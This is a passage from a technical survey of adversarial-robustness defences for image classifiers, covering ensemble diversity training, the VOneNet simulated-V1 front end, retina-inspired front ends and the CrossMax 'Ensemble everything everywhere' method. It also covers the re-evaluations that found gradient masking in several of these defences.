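| White-box attack, 3 members | 1.5 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 40.0 |
| White-box attack, 8 members | 3.2 | 12.0 | 37.0 | 57.9 |

Training the members separately gives almost no protection, even with eight of them. DVERGE looks much better, and improves as the ensemble grows, but its training time rises from 11 hours for three members to about 50 for eight. Cai and colleagues shorten training by giving each layer of one network several alternative copies. With two copies of each of 19 layers, a ResNet-20 contains 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible paths. They sample a few paths at a time and train each to resist the others' adversarial examples. The finished classifier uses only one path, so it takes no more computation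 to run than an ordinary network.

The white-box figures in the table turned out to be too high. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) attacked ensembles trained with all four methods and found that most of the defences they tested had 0% or nearly 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), which is below the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

The MORA paper gives two reasons why earlier attacks on ensembles trained for diversity had failed. These ensembles usually average their members' probabilities, which can mask the gradients. The diversity training also makes the members' gradients conflict, so their sum is small or inaccurate. In the worked example, the summed gradient was the best possible guide only because both streams were linear. MORA changes the weight of each member's gradient during the attack, according to how easy that member is to attack.

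Yu, Gao and Xu also found that an ensemble can fail while most of its members are still correct. If the ensemble adds raw scores, one member that is wrong by a wide margin can outweigh several that are narrowly right. Similarly, one attacked sensor can outweigh two clean ones.

Low transfer of attacks between members is also a poor measure of an ensemble's robustness. Suppose two linear streams have clean margins of 1 and gradients of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4). The gradients are at right angles, and an attack on one stream has no effect on the other, so transfer is zero. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change the first and last inputs at the same time, so the sum fails once the budget exceeds 0.25, just as each stream does alone. Gradients at right angles protect the sum only to the extent that they have opposite signs on some of the same inputs.

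*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that limiting how fast each ensemble member's output can change made the members individually more robust but also more alike, so adversarial examples transferred between them more often. Its remedy, LOTOS, trains corresponding layers of different members to be orthogonal, meaning they respond to different directions in their input. This reduced transfer and improved robustness to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model.

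Much of the later work combines diversity with adversarial training. *CARE* (2024) evaluated ensembles for security applications and found that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble defence. Its own method trains the ensemble on adversarial examples. *Learning from Peers* (2025) also treats diversity as part of adversarial training for ensembles.

Akumalla and colleagues used the same architecture for both streams and varied only the training data. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues tested whether varying the architecture as well makes networks fail on different inputs. They trained three pools of classifiers on MNIST digits. The networks in the first pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the second also differed in their training, and those in the third differed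 in starting weights, training and architecture. For each pool, they estimated how many altered versions of a picture an attacker needs to fool a given share of the networks.

Fooling the pool with mixed architectures took substantially more altered versions than fooling the other two at a budget of 0.05, and it still took more at larger budgets. Its networks were also more accurate, averaging 99.2% compared with 98.0% and 98.3%, and some may have been harder to attack individually, so diversity may not explain the whole difference. In a second experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 of the mixed networks further on labels from a single teacher network. Fooling 85% of the pool then took fewer altered versions, although each network was about as easy to attack as before.

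These counts apply to networks that make separate predictions, such as classifiers run by different companies. A classifier that adds its member networks' scores makes only one prediction, so the attacker needs only one image for which the summed scores favor a wrong class.

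## A simulated primary visual cortex as the first layer

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. It replaces the first layers of an ordinary image classifier with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. The model copies V1 in detail, whereas the object-and-scene network used only a loose analogy with the brain. They reported a gain of 18 percentage points on perturbed ImageNet pictures without adversarial training. That figure averages a large gain against very small attacks with a gain of about one point on ordinary image corruptions.

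### The link between V1 and robustness

The idea came from a correlation between how well networks predict V1 responses and how well they withstand adversarial attacks. Dapello and colleagues compared 30 trained networks with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaques viewing 450 images of textures and noise. For each network, they chose the layer that best matched the neurons, then fitted a linear regression from that layer to each neuron's responses. They scored each network by the share of the variation in the neurons' responses that the regression predicted on images not used to fit it. They also attacked each network with PGD.

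Among 30 networks, those that predicted V1 responses better also kept more accuracy under attack, with a correlation of 0.85. Three of the networks were ResNet-50s with adversarial training, and they predicted V1 responses better than any of the others. Without those three, the correlation was still 0.73.

This result doesn't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust. Adversarial training uses no brain data and still improved the match to V1. Robustness could therefore cause the resemblance, or both could result from something else, such as relying less on very fine detail. Building the resemblance in by hand was a reasonable way to test whether it causes robustness.

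### How the block works

The V1 model, called the VOneBlock, treats a 224-by-224-pixel image as covering 8 degrees of the visual field, so one degree is 28 pixels. It has three stages, none of which has trained weights.

The first stage is a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσₓσᵧ) · exp(−½(x′²/σₓ² + y′²/σᵧ²)) · cos(2πf·x′ + φ)

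Here x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after rotation by the filter's orientation, f is the number of stripe cycles per degree, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σₓ and σᵧ set the size of the patch. Neuroscientists had measured the preferred orientations, frequencies and sizes of many V1 neurons in the 1980s and in 2002. Dapello and colleagues drew φ at random from a uniform distribution and the other parameters at random from those measurements' distributions. The filters are 25 pixels wide, compared with 7 in an ordinary ResNet-50, and vary far more in size and frequency than trained first-layer filters.

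In the second stage, half of the 512 channels behave like simple cells and half like complex cells, the two main types of V1 neuron. If g_φ is the output of a Gabor filter at some position, the two responses are

simple cell: max(0, g_φ)

complex cell: √(g_φ² + g_φ₊₉₀²) / √2

The second term in the complex cell's formula comes from the same filter with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. When a striped pattern slides across the filter, the two outputs vary like A·cos t and A·sin t. Their squares always add to A², so the complex cell's response stays at A/√2. The response shows that stripes of a certain width and direction are present, but not exactly where the light and dark bands fall.

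The third stage adds noise. A V1 neuron gives a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same image, and the variance of the count is roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The block imitates this with

R = r + √r · z

where r is the response without noise and z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Actual Poisson counts are whole numbers, which would have blocked the gradient and made the network look more robust than it is. With the formula above, an attacker can differentiate through the noise.

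The amount of noise depends on the scale of r. Dapello and colleagues rescaled the responses to match the average V1 neuron's response, which is 0.324 spikes over 25 milliseconds. At that level, the standard deviation of the noise is √0.324, or 0.57, about 1.8 times the response. A 200-millisecond window would have lowered the ratio to about 0.85. Biological evidence doesn't determine which window is right, and they chose 25 milliseconds partly because shorter windows gave slightly better results under attack.

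A trained layer then compresses the 512 channels to the 64 that the rest of the ResNet-50 takes as input. Everything after the block is trained on ImageNet in the usual way, and the noise stays on during both training and classification.

### Results against attacks and corruptions

Dapello and colleagues attacked the whole network, including the block, with 64 steps of PGD. At each step they averaged the gradient over ten noise draws, as in expectation over transformation. They used two budgets in each of three norms, including the less common ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

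| Norm and budget | ResNet-50 with VOneBlock, % | Same network trained and tested without noise, % |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 1/1020 | 61.9 | 29.7 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 30.3 | 1.1 |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 65.3 | 43.7 |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 44.3 | 4.2 |
| ℓ1, 40 | 64.2 | 40.5 |
| ℓ1, 160 | 40.4 | 3.9 |
| Average | 51.1 | 20.5 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 averages 16.4% accuracy over the same six attacks and scores 0.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The VOneBlock also helped two other back ends, AlexNet and CORnet-S.

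All of these budgets are tiny. The smaller ℓ∞ budget is a quarter of one brightness step, too little for a monitor to display. The larger is one step, a quarter of the 4/255 usually used in ImageNet tests. Dapello and colleagues chose the smaller budgets to bring out differences between ordinary networks. That makes sense for studying a correlation, but results at those budgets are little evidence of security. At 4/255, VOneNet's accuracy is close to chance, while a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training is about 35% accurate.

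At the same accuracy, VOneNet tolerates perturbations about four times as large as an ordinary ResNet-50 does. That is a real improvement for a network with ordinary training, but the ResNet-50 tolerates only very small perturbations to begin with.

The corruption tests used ImageNet-C, which contains images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The baselines for VOneNet included adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255 and a training method designed for corruptions.

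| Accuracy on ImageNet, % | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With VOneBlock | Adversarial training | Training for corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 75.6 | 71.7 | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| Average of the six attacks | 16.4 | 51.1 | 52.3 | 17.3 |
| Common corruptions | 38.8 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 52.6 |

The overall gain of 18 points is the average of a 34.7-point gain on attacks and a 1.2-point gain on corruptions. Results varied widely by type of corruption. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on foggy ones.

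VOneNet also beats adversarial training by 3.3 points on this combined score, although adversarial training is slightly better against the attacks. The lead comes entirely from corruptions, where adversarial training does worse than no defence. A better argument for Dapello and colleagues' model is that it loses about 4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 13 for adversarial training, and doesn't require generating attacks during training.

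### How much of the gain comes from noise

Dapello and colleagues removed parts of the block one at a time, retrained the model, and found that the noise mattered far more than any other part. Without it, average accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points. Removing the complex cells lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, removing filters above 2 cycles per degree lowered it by 3.8, and removing the simple cells lowered it by 2.0. Drawing the filter parameters uniformly instead of from the measured distributions didn't reduce accuracy under attack (it changed by +0.4 ± 0.8 points).

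Without noise, the Gabor filters and cell types add only about 4 points to an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy under attack. Adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's improvement on the combined score, so the combined effect of the filters and noise is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

The block predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without its noise, but the two versions differ greatly in robustness, which weakens the original correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge this and say the relationship is far from resolved.

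Noise can raise measured robustness by interfering with the attack, which is the familiar problem with random defences, or by changing what the later layers learn. To separate these effects, Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise and switched the noise off for the attack and the test, and most of the gain remained.

A linear example shows how this is possible. Suppose the later layers compute a score as a weighted sum of the block's outputs, with weights w, and each output has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The score then has standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. To be reliable in training, the network needs a margin several times larger than that, say 3σ‖w‖. An attack that shifts the outputs by a vector a can change the score by at most ‖w‖·‖a‖, so it fails as long as ‖a‖ is below 3σ. This protection depends only on the trained weights, so it remains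 when the noise is off. However, ‖a‖ grows with the attacker's budget, so the protection fails at large enough budgets. In the real network, the noise varies between units and the later layers aren't linear, but the results follow the same pattern, with considerable protection at small budgets and almost none at 4/255.

### The reviewers' objections and the reply

Many defences that rely on noise had already failed by 2020, and the NeurIPS reviewers of *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020) knew this. One reviewer objected that the evaluation used only PGD, and not a strong version of it. The steps were only 1/32 of the budget, and the paper didn't mention random restarts. The reviewer also suspected that ten gradient samples per step were too few, because the noise is larger than the typical response. Another reviewer called the quality of the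 gradient estimates the main weakness. A third suspected that the noise explained the resistance to attacks and the Gabor filters explained the results on corruptions, and asked for separate scores because the combined score obscured this.

Dapello and colleagues answered the first set of objections with a stronger attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. They tried several step sizes and up to 128 gradient samples on 500 images. VOneNet's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary network. Five to ten random restarts didn't lower it further, and raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered it by only another half point. The original attack had been slightly too weak, but that didn't account for the result.

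They replied that VOneNet kept 70% of its gain under attack with the noise switched off, which implies an average accuracy of about 41% over the six attacks. The published paper says only "over half". The noise-free result is the strongest evidence in the paper, because a network without randomness is much easier to attack properly. They also attacked the noise-free version with a method that follows the boundary between classes to find the smallest successful change, and accuracy was nearly the same as under PGD.

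The team conceded that scores on common corruptions generally don't correlate with similarity to V1, which weakens the case for averaging them with adversarial scores. The most sceptical reviewer remained unsure why the block should work but supported acceptance, giving the team the benefit of the doubt because they had promised to release their code.

### Tests at the standard budget

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Su and Kempe put the simulated cortex block in front of a small convolutional network and tested the combination on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked it with AutoAttack and with 20 steps of PGD, using ten gradient samples per step. They then replaced the block with a scattering transform, a fixed sequence of mathematical filters that requires no measurements from animals.

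| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy, % | PGD, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | 58.66 | 9.47 | 27.57 |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.42 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Fixed random filters with V1 noise | 68.26 | 0.07 | 11.26 |
| Scattering, plain noise of 0.1 | 56.27 | 20.74 | 39.75 |
| Scattering, plain noise of 0.2 | 46.12 | 24.84 | 39.88 |
| Scattering without noise | 76.44 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
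| Adversarial training, no special front end | 58.07 | 31.49 | 26.18 |

AutoAttack was less effective than plain PGD against every noisy network in the table, sometimes leaving accuracy almost 20 points higher, so the lower PGD figures are the ones to use for these networks. Adversarial training beats the VOneBlock when each network is judged by its lowest accuracy under attack (26.18% against 9.47%), but the AutoAttack figures alone would reverse that ranking.

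Su and Kempe describe the block's robustness as weak but genuine. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the block, since they kept its default settings, which its inventors had chosen for much larger images. But the result agrees with the near-chance accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. The network with random filters also supports the claim that noise alone isn't enough, because it had the same noise but no Gabor filters and classified almost no images correctly under PGD.

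The scattering transform did much better. It filters the picture with wavelets (short wave patterns at several scales and orientations) and takes the size of each response. It then filters some of the results again and averages them over small neighbourhoods. Su and Kempe added noise of the same strength to every output and tuned only that strength.

The two front ends have a lot in common, although the paper's title suggests a contest between physics and neuroscience. The wavelets look much like Gabor filters, and taking the size of a wavelet response is the complex-cell formula up to a constant. The scattering version drops the simple cells, the measured distributions and the Poisson-like scaling of the noise, and adds local averaging. The V1 block therefore didn't need the fine biological detail to work, at least on CIFAR-10.

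Scattering is still no substitute for adversarial training. With noise of 0.1, its clean accuracy is about two points below that of the adversarially trained network, and its robust accuracy is at least five points lower. More noise narrows the gap in robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by another ten points.

### Whether the match to V1 is necessary

Local averaging is a form of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that low-pass filtering can match the VOneBlock without any other biological features. Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by skipping positions without blurring first, which can make fine patterns reappear as false coarse ones (aliasing). Feather and colleagues modified AlexNet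 to blur before it shrinks its feature maps, and compared it with an AlexNet that had a VOneBlock.

On ImageNet, the two networks were about equally robust to several types and sizes of attack, and both were clearly more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they are equally robust, and AlexNet is an old, weak classifier. Still, the V1 block did not outperform a simple blur in this comparison, which it would need to do to justify its added complexity.

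The same researchers also compared the networks with human vision. They adjusted random noise until it produced the same activations in a network as a real photograph, then asked people to name the object. People recognised the pictures made for the low-pass network more often than those made for the V1 network, so the V1 network was less human-like on this measure.

Low-pass filtering may not fully explain VOneNet's robustness. Removing the model's higher-frequency Gabor filters lowered its accuracy under attack by 3.8 points. But the cut was severe, leaving no filter with stripe cycles shorter than 14 pixels, and clean accuracy also fell by 4.7 points. The loss under attack may simply reflect a worse classifier.

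Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) argue the opposite in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They built two ResNet-18s with a V1 block, drawing the filters from the measured distributions in one and uniformly from the same range in the other. They trained four copies of each on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. On corrupted images, the version with measured distributions averaged 23.9% accuracy, against 21.8% for the uniform version and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It did better than the uniform version on all 15 types of corruption.

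The word "necessary" in Barbulescu and colleagues' title applies only to corruptions. They removed the noise from both networks and ran no adversarial attacks, and the earlier ablation found that the measured distributions did not help against attacks. The gain over an ordinary network is under two percentage points, which they report as a relative improvement of 7.85%.

Their explanation is that the measured distributions change which filters the later layers depend on. They estimated each group's influence by multiplying the number of filters, their average response and the size of the weights applied to their outputs. Filters for very fine stripes had the most influence in the uniform version, but with the measured distributions, influence shifted to somewhat coarser filters. Barbulescu and colleagues reject the idea that their network is just a low-pass filter, because it still contains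 many high-frequency filters. But shifting influence away from the finest detail is at least a mild form of low-pass filtering.

### Front ends that model the retina

V1 receives its signals from the retina through a relay station called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a fixed model of these earlier stages. Its first step adapts to the local light level:

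x_adapted = (x − m) / m, where m is the average brightness around the pixel

If brighter light multiplies every pixel by the same factor, the factor cancels and the output stays the same. Filters then compare a small centre with its surroundings, some of them using opposing colours such as red and green. One channel also divides its output by the local contrast, so faint and strong patterns produce more similar responses.

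On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged about 22.0% accuracy. Adding the V1 block raised this to 24.3%, adding the retina model raised it to 24.7%, and adding both raised it to 26.0%. With both, accuracy on clean images fell from 58.0% to 55.7%. The gains from the two blocks were largely additive, also with VGG16 as the back end, where the V1 block alone had helped very little.

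Piper and colleagues also left out the noise and tested only corruptions, so their gains may not extend to attacks. Dividing by the local brightness m makes a network steadier under changes in lighting, but it also enlarges small changes in dark areas, which can make the network more sensitive to attacks. A change of 8/255 to one pixel becomes about 0.06 after adaptation where m is 0.5, and about 0.31 where m is 0.1.

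*Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (Stracke, Nimmermann et al., 2025) uses a simpler retinal model as a front end to help networks cope with changes in lighting. The model subtracts the average of several blurred copies of a picture from the original, which leaves mostly edges. With this front end, networks trained for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, on the Cityscapes street scenes did about as well as before on similar scenes and better at night. They kept their accuracy even when the weakest 70% of the contrast values were set to zero. These results are good evidence of robustness to changes in lighting.

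The boldest recent claim about attacks comes from Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. Yue and colleagues model the retina as a grid with one light-sensitive cell per pixel, where the voltage V of cell i follows

c · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + Σⱼ g_gap(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

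Iᵢ is the input from the pixel, and the first term on the right pulls the cell back to its resting voltage E_L. The sum over neighbouring cells pulls its voltage towards theirs, which smooths the picture. The model simulates 300 milliseconds for each picture and passes each cell's highest voltage to an ordinary classifier.

With this filter, a ResNet-50 kept 56.94% accuracy under FGSM and 47.52% under PGD, more than with adversarial training in the same tests. Training on pictures with random black and white pixels raised these figures to 75.71% and 83.09%. The ordinary network scored roughly 89% without an attack. An Inception-v3 network improved similarly, to 79.44% under FGSM and 84.98% under PGD.

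These last figures look like gradient masking, because both networks kept more accuracy under PGD than under FGSM. A likely cause is the length of the filter's computation, which took 600 layers when Yue and colleagues rewrote it as a neural network.

They also report that the filter's advantage disappears if gradients can pass through it during training, and interpret this as a reason why the brain sends no feedback to the retina. But if the filter's settings are fixed, letting gradients through doesn't change how the classifier behind it learns. The advantage must have disappeared either because training altered the filter or because the attack gained a gradient it could use. An attack that skips the filter and follows the classifier's own gradient, like the one that broke the denoising front end, would help distinguish these explanations.

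## An ensemble of image resolutions and network layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from how eyes move, whereas the V1 and retina models copy the wiring of early vision. Their classifier receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of one network. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 without adversarial training, which would have ranked third on RobustBench. Stronger attacks have since reduced the robust accuracy of their released models to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

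### From eye movements to stacked copies

Human eyes make small involuntary jumps (microsaccades) of roughly 2 to 100 arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. The centre of the eye can resolve about one arcminute, so even the smallest jump shifts the image by more than the finest visible detail. Larger movements bring an object into or out of this sharp region, so the brain receives it at several levels of blur and with varying amounts of colour. The standard explanation for microsaccades is that they stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust, citing a 2018 finding by Elsayed and colleagues that adversarial images partly fool people who see them only very briefly.

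An ordinary classifier receives one still frame. The multi-resolution design replaces it with a stack, which the program builds as follows:

1. Make four copies of the 32-by-32-pixel picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and enlarge each one back to 32 by 32.
2. Add random noise to each copy, both at its reduced size and after enlargement. Shift the copy by up to three pixels and slightly vary its contrast and the strength of its colours.
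3. Place the four copies on top of each other. Each has three colour channels, so the network receives 12 channels instead of 3.

The network is a ResNet-152 pretrained to classify ImageNet images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced its first layer to accept the 12 channels and its last layer to predict the CIFAR classes, then trained the whole network for a few more epochs.

The coarse copies make some attacks harder. Each value in the 4-by-4 copy summarises a block of about 8 by 8 pixels. If an attacker raises half the values in a block by 8/255 and lowers the other half by the same amount, the changes roughly cancel. To alter the coarse copy, the attacker has to raise or lower most of the block's values together, which tends to produce shapes instead of fine noise. The attack budget allows such changes, however, and the 32-by-32 copy still contains every fine pattern the attacker adds.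 The stack's protection therefore depends on how heavily the trained network relies on each copy.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the description of the method and 0.2 in the training details, about three to six times the attack budget of 0.031. As with VOneNet, noise on this scale may make the network steadier, but it can also interfere with the attacker's gradients.

With the stack alone, the network had 41.44% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but this depended on a very low learning rate. Higher rates also gave good clean accuracy but little robustness, and robust accuracy peaked early in training and then fell. The denoising front end that masked its gradients also needed a very low learning rate, though this may be a coincidence.

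### What the middle layers still get right

The second part of the design comes from an experiment with linear probes. A linear probe is a single trained layer that predicts the class from the activations of one network layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a probe to each layer of a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10, then attacked the network's final output at a budget of 8/255. Most of the probes lost little accuracy. The probability that the probes gave to the attacker's target class rose only in the last few layers. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, most layers still contained features typical of a dog.

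They then attacked the probes at individual layers. Accuracy fell to 0% at the layer under attack, but the damage was mostly local. Attacks on early layers had little effect on the middle and late ones, and attacks on middle layers had little effect on the early and late ones. A probe at a late layer can be right when one at an earlier layer is wrong, even though the late layer receives its input from the earlier one, because a probe uses only a few directions in a layer's activations and later layers can use information that the probe ignores.

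A companion workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, presents the same results. *Analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing* provides some independent support. It trained probes to detect simple concepts, such as colour, in models based on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Attacks changed the probes' outputs only in the later layers.

By contrast, *LAFEAT* (2021) found that attacking the 17th convolutional layer of a wide residual network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 disrupted features throughout the network and made the final answer wrong. Whether the disruption stays local therefore seems to depend on the network and on how the attacker searches.

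Even where an attack's effect stays local to one layer, this is weak evidence for a defence. Changing the other layers doesn't help an attack on the last layer, so such an attack usually leaves them alone. Someone attacking the combined prediction would target many layers at once, just as they can target the sum of an object stream and a scene stream. The probes show that one layer's errors need not spread to the rest, but a defence works only if every perturbation within the budget leaves enough layers correct.

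### How CrossMax combines predictions

A plain average of the layers' scores would be easy to attack, because one layer with an extreme score can outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took their alternative, CrossMax, from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that no bidder can set the price alone. Let Z(n, c) be the score that predictor n gives to class c. CrossMax has three steps:

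1. Z′(n, c) = Z(n, c) − the highest score that predictor n gives to any class
2. Z″(n, c) = Z′(n, c) − the highest Z′ that any predictor gives to class c
3. final score of class c = the median of Z″(n, c) over the predictors

The ensemble predicts the class with the highest final score. When the predictors are layers of one network, the third step uses the second- or third-highest value instead of the median, because the early layers are less accurate than the late ones.

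Suppose three predictors score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has pushed the third one strongly towards "car". Each bracket gives the scores for dog, cat and car.

| | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | (4, 1, 0) | (0, −3, −4) | (0, −1, −4) |
| Predictor 2 | (3, 1, 1) | (0, −2, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Predictor 3 | (0, 0, 12) | (−12, −12, 0) | (−12, −10, 0) |
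| Mean | (2.3, 0.7, 4.3) | (−4.0, −5.7, −2.0) | (−4.0, −3.7, −2.0) |
| Median | (3, 1, 1) | (0, −3, −2) | (0, −1, −2) |

Averaging the original scores selects car because the third predictor's score of 12 outweighs the others. CrossMax with the median selects dog, which has a final score of 0, compared with −1 for cat and −2 for car.

In this example, the median of the original scores would also have picked dog, so the subtractions weren't needed. They did help in tests on ten separately trained ResNet-18s. At a budget of 4/255, the ensemble had 4% robust accuracy with neither subtraction, 4% with only the first, 0% with only the second, and 22% with both in the order above. Reversing the order gave 0%. At 6/255, CrossMax was about 17 times as accurate as a plain average, whose accuracy was close to zero.

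The second subtraction is hard to justify as a way of finding the right class. It makes a class's final score equal to the median of Z′ minus its maximum, so the score measures how much the predictors' scores for that class differ, regardless of how high they are. If all three predictors gave the scores (4, 1, 0), every class would get a final score of 0 and CrossMax could not choose between them.

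The same formula suggests how CrossMax might mask gradients. In the example, the final score for cat is predictor 1's Z′ minus predictor 2's. An attacker who follows the gradient to raise this score will push predictor 1 towards cat and predictor 2 away from it, even though predictor 2 was closer to answering "cat". The final score for dog stays at exactly 0 as long as two of the three predictors rank dog first, so its gradient is zero and doesn't help the attacker either.

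In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Keller Jordan tested for this directly with ten networks. Under a PGD attack on the CrossMax ensemble, the ensemble's accuracy was 77.8%. A plain average of the ten networks scored 78.4% on the same images, so the attack had failed to find perturbations that did much harm to either. Jordan then ran PGD against the plain average and tested both on the resulting images. Accuracy fell to 2.2% for the CrossMax ensemble and 2.4% for the plain average.

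CrossMax therefore added no robustness in this test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured only about 17% for their ten-network ensemble, and Jordan suggests that their stronger version of PGD partly overcame the masking. The test applied CrossMax to separate networks, without the stacked copies or the intermediate layers, so it doesn't show how robust the complete design is.

### The reported results

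Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best model uses CrossMax twice, first to combine the layers of one network into what they call a self-ensemble, and then to combine three self-ensembles from different training runs. They tested the models with the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which here consisted of two gradient attacks. For each model, they report an overall robust accuracy and the accuracy after each attack. The table gives the overall accuracy and the lower of the two per-attack accuracies.

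| ResNet-152 with stacked copies | CIFAR-10, overall, % | CIFAR-10, lower figure, % | CIFAR-100, overall, % | CIFAR-100, lower figure, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ensemble | 41.44 | 21.88 | 25.00 | 13.28 |
| Self-ensemble | 53.12 | 43.75 | 46.29 | 30.08 |
| Three self-ensembles | 71.88 | 68.75 | 48.16 | 37.32 |
| Three self-ensembles, adversarial training | 78.13 | 72.65 | 51.28 | 43.04 |

The adversarial training in the last row used only a single FGSM step per image for a few epochs. The three self-ensembles had a clean accuracy of 90.20% on CIFAR-10 and 67.71% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 87.00% and 61.17% with it.

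The best RobustBench models at the time had 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Going by the overall figures, the design without adversarial training nearly matched the CIFAR-10 record and beat the CIFAR-100 record by more than five percentage points. With adversarial training, it beat the CIFAR-10 record by about four points and the CIFAR-100 record by almost nine.

These leads mostly disappear with the lower figures. On CIFAR-100, the model without adversarial training falls about five points behind the record, and the one with adversarial training roughly matches it. An overall robust accuracy should not be higher than the accuracy after one of the attacks it includes, and the classifier's randomness is probably why it is higher here. AutoAttack counts an image as broken once a perturbation works, but the perturbation sometimes fails when the classifier is run again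 on the finished image with fresh noise. If so, the lower figure is more relevant when an attacker can submit an image several times.

The CIFAR-10 results for these ensembles also come from only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four points. This error is as large as the reported lead over the record.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking. When they replaced the second-highest score with a plain mean in an adversarially trained self-ensemble on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that accuracy would have fallen much further if choosing the second-highest score had been masking the gradients. This is a reasonable check on one component, but the version with the mean kept the noisy copies and both subtractions, which could also have masked the gradients.

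### The re-evaluation

Yu, Gao and Xu warned in 2022 that the leading attacks could not reliably evaluate ensemble defences. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) examined this ensemble defence within months of its publication, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. The corrected version is titled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image and found a surface full of spikes, which makes the gradient a poor guide for an attack. They attribute this gradient masking to both the classifier's randomness and its method of combining predictions. Each run of the classifier draws new noise several times larger than the attacker's steps, and a small change to the image can change which layer supplies the median or second-highest score.

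They also ran the planted-example test, in which the attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of the known adversarial examples. Its results therefore can't support a claim of 72% robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages with standard adaptive techniques. Robust accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% for the CIFAR-10 model and from 47.9% to 13.6% for the CIFAR-100 model. All the attacks kept perturbations within 8/255. The final figures have standard errors of about three points because only 100 test images were used, but these errors are far smaller than the drops.

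The models came from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's released code, which did not include the adversarially trained versions, so the claims of 78% and 51% remained untested. Those versions are probably more robust, because adversarial training usually helps. But they use the same noisy copies and CrossMax rule, and their scores come from the same kind of attack, so there is little reason to trust the reported figures.

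Some of the robustness seems real. An ordinary network has about 0% accuracy at this budget, and Zhang and colleagues did not reduce either model's accuracy that far. The defence that masks random pixels kept a similar level of accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it, and both defences trained the network on heavily altered images. Adversarial training still provides much more robustness. Even the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

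### A bug in the first attack

The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but the attack exceeded its own limit on perturbation size. Fort (2025) describes how he found the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every perturbation, and examined the original program after getting inconsistent results.

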